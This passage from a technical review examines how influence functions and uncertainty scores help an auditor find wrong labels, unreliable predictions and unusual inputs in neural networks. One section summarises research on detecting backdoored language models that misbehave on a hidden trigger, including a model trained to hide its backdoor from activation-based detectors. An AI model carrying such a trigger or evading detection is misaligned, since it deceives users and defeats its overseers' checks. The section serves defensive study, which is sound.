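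Self-influence can miss a wrong label that the network has memorised. If the network gives that label a probability of 0.999, the slope is only 0.001 and the self-influence almost disappears. Sung-Yub Kim and colleagues addressed this kind of failure in *GEX* (2023). They showed that the usual influence estimate averages the product of two linearised changes in loss over parameters drawn from a Laplace approximation. They replaced the linearised changes with the actual ones, which can be large even where the slope is tiny. Because a singular Hessian makes the Laplace approximation unreliable, they also replaced its samples with a geometric ensemble, which is a set of networks collected during further training. Their method detected wrong labels better than the influence approximations they compared it with.

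*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) reports even better detection than the geometric ensemble, LiSSA and *DataInf* at every noise level tested. Its method measures each example's influence on a validation set with clean labels, which an auditor may not have.

Success on simple images may not carry over to harder data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found over 90% of the wrong labels among handwritten digits, with under 1% false alarms. On chest X-rays, mislabelled images still had higher scores on average than correctly labelled ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped much more. The researchers suggest that limited training data, the network's complexity and their use of a last-layer Hessian caused the greater overlap.

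### What an auditor can infer

A high rank is a good reason to inspect an example. In the tests above, the top of a ranking contained far more relevant text or wrong labels than a random selection would, and more exact curvature usually improved the ranking. The exact order is much less informative, since it can change with the approximation or the random seed. To learn why a model gave one answer instead of another, the auditor should rank examples by the difference between their influences on the two answers. The ranking is also worth comparing with a text search, because it adds little if both find the same examples.

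The magnitude of a score is harder to use. Some scores have no meaningful magnitude, including those of Sindlinger and colleagues, who scaled every gradient to the same length. For other scores, leverage and damping usually make the estimate smaller than the effect of retraining, but errors in a small undamped eigenvalue can make it far too large. Even a high LDS does not show that the scale is right. Calibrating a claim such as "this source accounts for 5% of the model's performance" therefore requires retraining at least a few models.

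A low score is the weakest evidence about what retraining would do, because examples that each score low can have a large effect together. Suppose 50 identical sentences train a model to output 1 instead of 0 in some situation. With squared loss, a gradient of 1 and a damping of 1, the model's output is $50/51$, or about 0.98. Removing one sentence lowers it by 0.0004, and the influence function predicts this almost exactly. For removing all 50, the summed scores predict a fall of 0.02, but the output would actually fall by 0.98, to 0, which is about 50 times as much.

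An example can also score low because the model has memorised it, leaving its gradient almost zero, or because a truncation discards the directions in which the example matters. A low score therefore does not show that a document, let alone a whole source, had no influence on the model.

An auditor therefore needs retraining to support a claim that a model would lack an ability without certain data, that a source had no effect, or that deleting it would remove a behaviour. The auditor has to remove the whole group, including close copies, and compare several runs. If the effect is as large as the standard deviation between random seeds, the auditor needs about 16 runs with the data and 16 without for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. An effect half that size requires about 63 of each. When the question concerns one particular network, the auditor can instead fix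 the initialisation and data order, as Lee and colleagues did by resuming from a saved optimiser state, but only the developer is likely to have the necessary records.

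## Do the uncertainty scores pick out unreliable predictions?

An auditor deciding which of a model's answers to check by hand needs a score for each prediction, so the disagreement about small eigenvalues matters here too. If damping only removes numerical noise, a damped score should pick out the unreliable predictions, but if the uncertainty lies in the flat directions, damping should hide some of the least reliable ones. The evidence is hard to interpret because researchers want different things from a score.

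### Ranking, coverage and unfamiliar inputs

Some researchers want predictions with higher uncertainty scores to tend to have larger errors. Others use the score to build intervals and want correct coverage, meaning that a 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. Still others want to use it to detect inputs unlike the training data.

A method can do one of these well and another badly. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained networks to forecast air pollution in Beijing and used data from Guangzhou, which has a different climate, as the unfamiliar inputs. None of their methods was a Laplace approximation. They included variational methods, which learn a probability distribution over the weights during training, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that the optimiser visits.

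| Method | Share of true values inside the intervals | AUROC for Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 31% | 0.73 |
| Variational, all weights | 79% | 0.49 |
| Variational, low-rank weights | 79% | 0.71 |
| SWAG | 97% | 0.59 |

The ensemble was the best at recognising data from the other city, but most of the true values fell outside its intervals. Few fell outside SWAG's intervals, partly because those intervals were very wide. Discarding the least certain fifth of predictions helped the low-rank method most, reducing its average error by 17.4%.

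### Resampling uncertainty estimation

Schulam and Saria designed resampling uncertainty estimation mainly to rank errors. For each bootstrap sample, their algorithm shifts the parameters with the damped first-order formula, then runs the network. The score is the standard deviation of the resulting predictions.

They justify the score by two older criteria for a reliable prediction. Under the density criterion, the training data should contain similar inputs. Under the local-fit criterion, the model should have small errors on those inputs. For a network with one output, the squared score is approximately

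$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i^2\left[g(x)^{\top}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g(x_i)\right]^2,$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the prediction at $x$ and $r_i$ is the slope of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the output. For half the squared error, $r_i$ is the model's error. The squared bracket measures how similarly the model treats $x$ and $x_i$, so the score adds up the squared errors on similar training examples. This meets the local-fit criterion, which the Laplace variance ignores because it contains no errors.

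The case for the density criterion is weaker. Schulam and Saria argue that many similar examples make the loss steep, which shrinks the inverse and lowers the score. But if an input resembles no training example, every bracket, and therefore the score, can be close to zero. With heavy damping, the score can be lowest where, under the density criterion, it should be highest.

They tested the ranking on eight regression data sets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. Over 20 random splits of each data set, they measured how well each score separated predictions within a given error tolerance from those outside it. Resampling beat three alternatives on most data sets and tolerances: a Laplace approximation, an estimate of how densely the training inputs surround the test input, and a version of the bootstrap that takes one gradient step and ignores curvature. On the power plant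 data, every method had an AUC below 0.56, little better than chance.

Schulam and Saria then turned each score into a Gaussian forecast centred on the network's prediction, with a variance equal to the squared score plus the label noise estimated from the training errors. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better). They copied the ensemble figures from an earlier paper.

| Data set | Resampling | One gradient step | Laplace | Deep ensemble |
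|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2.54 | 2.55 | 4.12 | 2.39 |
| Concrete | 3.36 | 3.40 | 4.09 | 3.05 |
| Energy | 2.27 | 2.32 | 3.66 | 1.40 |
| Robot arm | −0.34 | −0.32 | 0.11 | −1.19 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.33 | −3.01 | −2.74 | −4.17 |
| Power plant | 2.88 | 2.90 | 4.51 | 2.78 |
| Wine | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.47 | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 3.02 | 2.99 | 3.88 | 1.18 |

On every data set, resampling did better than Laplace but worse than the ensemble. The comparison with the ensemble is unfair for the robot arm, naval, power plant and wine data, because Schulam and Saria trained on only about 600 examples there to imitate a shortage of data. On the other four data sets they trained on 90% of the data, and the ensemble still did better, by a wide margin on energy and yacht.

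The power plant row also shows why likelihood is a poor test of ranking. Resampling came within 0.10 of the ensemble on likelihood there, although its score barely separated good predictions from bad ones. When label noise makes up most of the forecast's variance, a useless score lowers the likelihood only slightly.

### Why Laplace scored so badly

The Laplace results are poor enough to suggest a problem with the set-up. Prices in the Housing data have a standard deviation of about 9.2 thousand dollars. A forecast that gave every house the average price, with that standard deviation, would score about 3.64. Laplace scored a worse 4.12. For a Gaussian forecast with small errors, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 25 thousand dollars, so the forecasts were far too wide.

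Schulam and Saria chose $\lambda$ so that the smallest eigenvalue of the damped Hessian was at least 1. In a flat direction, the Laplace standard deviation can then be close to 1. The Housing network has 751 parameters, so if most directions are nearly flat, a typical sample lies about $\sqrt{751}\approx27$ from the trained parameters. Schulam and Saria ran the original network, not the linearised one, with these sampled parameters. In the tests by Immer and colleagues, doing the same ruined an image classifier's accuracy. Here the forecast stays centred on the trained network's prediction, so the samples harm it by making it too wide.

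The same $\lambda$ has almost the opposite effect on resampling, which barely moves the parameters in directions where the curvature is much smaller than the damping. Its samples therefore stay near the trained network and avoid the problem. Schulam and Saria suggest that resampling may outperform Laplace because of its connection to robust statistics. This may be partly right, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effects of $\lambda$ and of sampling the original network. A fairer test would use the linearised Laplace approximation with a tuned prior.

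### What higher-order influence adds

In *Discriminative Jackknife*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020) wanted intervals with correct coverage that are wider for less accurate predictions. They started from the jackknife, which retrains the model without each training example in turn and records the error $r_i$ on the removed example. The simplest jackknife interval is the prediction plus or minus the 90th percentile of these errors. Its width is the same for every prediction, so it can't be used to rank predictions by reliability.

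The discriminative jackknife also uses how much the prediction at $x$ changes when each example is left out. If $f_{-i}(x)$ is the prediction without example $i$, the interval for a target of 90% runs from the 10th percentile of $f_{-i}(x)-r_i$ to the 90th percentile of $f_{-i}(x)+r_i$. The interval is wider where the prediction depends heavily on individual examples.

To avoid retraining the network $n$ times, Alaa and van der Schaar estimate each removal with influence functions and add a second-order term. For a summed loss, this gives

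$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i+H^{-1}\left(\nabla^2\ell_i\right)H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

Their printed algorithm subtracts the second term, but their expansion requires adding it. This term accounts for the curvature lost when the example is removed. In a linear model with squared error, it equals the usual influence estimate multiplied by the example's leverage $h$. Higher-order terms multiply the usual estimate by $h^2$, $h^3$ and so on, and the full series sums to the factor $1/(1-h)$ by which ordinary influence functions underestimate the effect of a removal. In the two-parameter model, where $h=0.5$, adding successive terms raises the estimated shift in the flat coordinate from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75, approaching the true value of 10.

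The correction also makes the estimate more sensitive to ill-conditioning. The second-order term contains $H^{-1}$ twice, so an error in a small eigenvalue can affect this term more than it affects the first-order term.

In a one-dimensional example with most of the training inputs near zero, the first-order intervals had the same width everywhere, while the second-order intervals widened away from zero, where data were scarce. First-order shifts also vary with $x$ in principle, so they were probably too small to notice next to the errors $r_i$.

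Alaa and van der Schaar then tested the method on four regression data sets with a target coverage of 90%.

| Method | Yacht | Housing | Energy | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative jackknife | 95.9% | 99.8% | 98.1% | 93.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 70.4% | 5.0% | 10.1% | 89.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0% | 19.4% | 23.6% | 21.8% |

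The jackknife reached its target on all four, though 99.8% coverage for a 90% interval means the interval is wider than necessary. It was also good at picking out the tenth of predictions with the largest errors, with an average precision between 0.77 and 0.88. But it was never the outright best, and dropout, backpropagation and the ensemble all did better on Energy.

The table is less informative about the other methods, because some of their networks were poorly trained. On Housing, the mean squared error was 34 for the jackknife's network, 113 for dropout and 221 for probabilistic backpropagation. Predicting the average price for every house would give about 85. On Yacht, the ensemble also had a larger error than a constant prediction. Well-trained versions of these methods might have had much better coverage.

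The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the measured coverage. For a 90% target, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 80%, and only if the expansion includes infinitely many terms. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (Abad, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) cites an objection that any practical version loses this guarantee on finite data, because influence functions only approximate the effect of removing an example.

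### What conformal calibration can repair

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage without an accurate Hessian. In the simplest version, the user holds out $m$ labelled examples from training and divides the model's absolute error on each example by that example's uncertainty score. For a 90% target, let $q$ be the $\lceil0.9(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these ratios. The interval for a new input is the model's prediction plus or minus $q$ times the input's uncertainty score.

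If the new example comes from the same source as the set-aside ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering, so the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time on average. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means the order of the examples carries no information. Abad and colleagues note that the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong.

Calibration also makes the units of the scores irrelevant, because multiplying all the scores by a constant divides $q$ by the same constant and leaves the intervals unchanged. A score with an arbitrary scale, such as the local ensemble score, can therefore produce intervals with correct average coverage.

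Setting data aside leaves less for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this, but it needs a new training run for every combination of test input, candidate label and omitted example. Abad and colleagues replaced those runs with influence estimates. On a synthetic problem with 1,000 training examples and 100 test inputs, this reduced the computing time from about five days to less than an hour. Stronger regularisation made the approximation more accurate. However, the theory assumes a convex loss, and the method loses the exact guarantee of full conformal prediction, so setting data aside is safer for a large network.

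Calibration can't improve a poor ranking, though. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with errors of standard deviation 1, and 10% are hard, with errors of standard deviation 10. If the score is the same for every input, calibrating for 90% overall coverage gives every prediction an interval of about ±2.32, which covers 98% of the easy cases but only 18% of the hard ones. If the score were proportional to the typical error, the calibrated intervals would cover 90% of each group.

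The guarantee also no longer holds when the data change. If half of the inputs after deployment are hard, the coverage of the same intervals falls to 58%. A better score would prevent this only if it still tracked the errors on the new data, which the old calibration examples can't show. Average coverage is therefore the easiest property to repair, but an auditor learns little from it about individual predictions.

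### Replacing the inverse with the identity

Heavy damping makes the inverse Hessian close to a multiple of the identity in most directions. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) conclude in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that uncertainty estimates for large models may not need the Hessian. Their score for uncertainty about the parameters is $\|g\|^2$, the squared length of the gradient of the predicted probability $p$. They combine it with $p(1-p)$, which represents uncertainty that more data would not remove.

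They also argue that a poor estimate of the Hessian can work worse than ignoring curvature altogether. The developers of most language models don't publish the training data, so an outsider has to estimate the curvature from other text. To test how the choice of text matters, they fine-tuned a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Curvature estimates from a single subject area made the model look too certain about that area. Using the identity matrix, which ignores curvature, gave nearly the same ranking as the full Hessian, with a rank correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for the single-subject estimates.

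However, the gradient norm can rank inputs wrongly even when most directions have similar curvature, because predictions may depend mainly on the few steep ones. In the two-parameter model, the squared gradient norm is 25 for a training input and 1 for a test input whose gradient lies in the flat direction, so the training input appears far more uncertain. With $\lambda=1$, the linearised Laplace variance is 0.25 for the training input and 0.99 for the test input, which reverses the ranking.

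In comparisons with near-exact posteriors for small networks, the Laplace approximation was hardly better than the gradient norm for classification. On a nonlinear regression problem, however, its rank correlation with the reference was 0.97, compared with 0.81 for the gradient norm. The two scores may agree in classification partly because the gradient of a probability contains the factor $p(1-p)$ whatever matrix the user chooses, so both shrink when the network is confident. In tests on classifiers of different sizes, the gradient norm became less accurate at intermediate sizes and recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters.

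They then tested whether the scores could pick out wrong answers from four language models. The table gives the average AUROC on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |

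The gradient norm alone was close to chance on TriviaQA. A model can be confidently wrong about a fact without being sensitive to small changes in its parameters. On TruthfulQA, adding the gradient norm to $p(1-p)$ helped a little, and the combination beat asking the model to judge its own answer. The combination was also 46 to 107 times faster than methods that generate several answers. But Grünefeld and colleagues say the results vary too much to rely on for individual predictions. A detector fitted to three models did no better than chance on the fourth, so a threshold for one model may be useless for another.

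Grünefeld and colleagues chose not to judge their score by how well it flags unfamiliar inputs. For a linear classifier, parameter uncertainty can correctly be low on an input far from all the training data, if every plausible setting of the parameters puts that input on the same side of the boundary. An auditor who wants to find unfamiliar inputs needs a score designed for that purpose.

### Flagging anomalous behaviour

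In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use influence to check whether a model is handling an input in its normal way. They mostly test this on backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. The user supplies a small set of trusted examples. The method adds noise to the parameters with the same kind of sampler as Bayesian influence functions, and records the losses on the trusted examples and the test input. It uses the model's own answer as the label for the test input, so it doesn't need the correct one. The method treats the input as normal if its loss rises and falls with the trusted losses, and flags it if the correlation is low.

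On language models with backdoors, the method had an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting. One model misbehaved only when a biography described the user as a software engineer. On this model, the method scored 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four methods that inspect the network's internal activations. Training a model to hide its backdoor from activation-based methods did not help it evade this one.

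Keenan and colleagues attribute the result to flat directions, in which the loss on normal data barely changes. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should mainly use these directions. They checked this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters. It took 208 eigenvectors of the Hessian to account for 90% of the squared length of the loss gradients for normal inputs, and 1,605 for inputs with the trigger. This is direct evidence that the share of a gradient in flat directions can reveal unusual behaviour.

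It is less clear that the inverse Hessian contributes much to the detection. Under the conversion used earlier for Bayesian influence, the sampler settings correspond to a damping of about 100 on the average loss for images and about 5,000 for language models. These figures are rough because the sampler also rescales each parameter's steps. With so much damping, the method may come close to comparing the directions of plain gradients. In a test on one image classifier, detection worked best when the sampler stayed close to the trained parameters, which fits this explanation.

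The results were weaker for ordinary unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, an adapted version had an AUROC of 0.865 for similar-looking images from other data sets and 0.904 for very different ones. A simple nearest-neighbour method scored 0.906 and 0.930. A version that examined all the test images together reached 0.939 on the very different images, but a user who has to judge each input as it arrives can't use it. Scoring was also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on a two-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods based on activations.

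### Laplace methods for larger networks

In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) take the opposite approach to local ensembles. They let the parameters vary only along a few of the steepest directions of the GGN. Their posterior also uses the average training loss instead of the usual sum, so $n$ examples count as one. They add directions until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a set of calibration labels.

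On a synthetic regression problem with 50 training examples, this took two directions with the average loss and 31 with the summed loss. With 1,000 examples, it still took two with the average loss but 43 with the sum. On the concrete data, with a network of about a million parameters, three directions were enough with the average loss, while 50 directions with the sum covered only about 60% of the labels. Edeling and Coveney conclude that the standard posterior shrinks too much as data accumulate.

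A simpler explanation for the low coverage is that Edeling and Coveney's intervals appear to include only the uncertainty about the network's output, not the label noise. The linearised Laplace variances at the training inputs sum to at most the number of directions times the noise variance. With 50 directions and 1,000 examples, their average is at most 5% of the noise variance. An interval extending two standard deviations either side of the prediction would then cover about 35% of noisy labels, even if the network's predictions were perfect. Edeling and Coveney measured about 40% for the linearised version. Adding the noise variance, as Schulam and Saria did, would remove most of the shortfall.

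With the average loss, each direction can contribute as much as the full noise variance, so a few directions make the intervals wide enough to cover the labels. Average coverage is good, but the intervals no longer narrow as data are added. Their width also doesn't reflect whether a prediction depends on directions the data barely constrain, because the method has removed those directions.

The larger spread also damaged a network that generates molecules as strings of characters. The original network, with 1.6 million weights, produced 8,692 valid molecules in 10,000 attempts. Varying its weights along one, two or three directions under the average loss lowered this number to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435, respectively. Under the summed loss, it stayed around 8,700.

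Edeling and Coveney suggest extending their method to fine-tuned language models, for which a Laplace method called Laplace-LoRA already exists. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by learning small updates to some of its weight matrices, which often makes the model overconfident. Laplace-LoRA fits a Laplace approximation to those updates alone and sets the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood. Edeling and Coveney say it improves both calibration and likelihood. Temperature scaling can also correct overconfidence without changing which answer is most likely, so an auditor should compare Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling as well as with an ensemble, and check separately whether it ranks errors better.

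### Checks for an auditor

Since the damping can determine the result, the auditor should recompute the scores with $\lambda$ ten times smaller and ten times larger. The table shows how the damping affects the scores for a training input of the two-parameter model and for a test input whose gradient has length 1 in the flat direction. The resampling columns assume training errors of size 1.

| Damping $\lambda$ | Laplace, training input | Laplace, flat input | Resampling, training input | Resampling, flat input |
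|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 9.1 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.0001 |

Both methods rate the flat input as more uncertain when $\lambda=0.1$ and less uncertain when $\lambda=10$, but they disagree when $\lambda=1$. If a ranking changes like this on real data, it depends on the damping as much as on the evidence. A stable ranking is more reassuring, but only if $\lambda$ lies within the range of the eigenvalues. If $\lambda$ is far above all of them, every score is close to a multiple of a plain gradient product, which by itself keeps the ranking stable.

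The auditor should also report the share of each prediction's gradient that lies in flat directions, calculated as the squared local ensemble score divided by $\|g\|^2$. For the two inputs in the table, this share is 0.01% and 100%. The report should include the gradient's length too, because a large share of a tiny gradient may hardly affect the prediction. A high share is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an error, since confident outputs can also make a direction look flat.

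Retraining a few models provides a check that doesn't depend on the Hessian. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, separate the variation due to the sample of training data, $D$, from the variation due to the training procedure, such as the random start and the order of the data:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid D]\big)+\mathbb E_D\big(\mathrm{Var}[f(x)\mid D]\big).$$

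Resampling with influence functions is meant to estimate how much predictions vary with the training sample, while an ordinary ensemble, trained on the same data with different seeds, measures how much they vary with the seed. Retraining on bootstrap samples with new seeds includes both sources of variation. With five models, the standard deviation at a single input is uncertain by about 35%, so the auditor should compare the rankings over several hundred inputs. Models that agree can still be wrong, because they can all learn the same misleading feature.

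The auditor should never treat a low resampling variance as a sign of safety, whatever the other checks show. Memorised training examples or heavy damping can make the variance low, and it doesn't include the effect of changing the random seed. At $\lambda=10$, resampling gives the flat input in the table about 1/2000 of the variance it gives the training input, even though the data barely constrain the parameter that determines the flat input's prediction.
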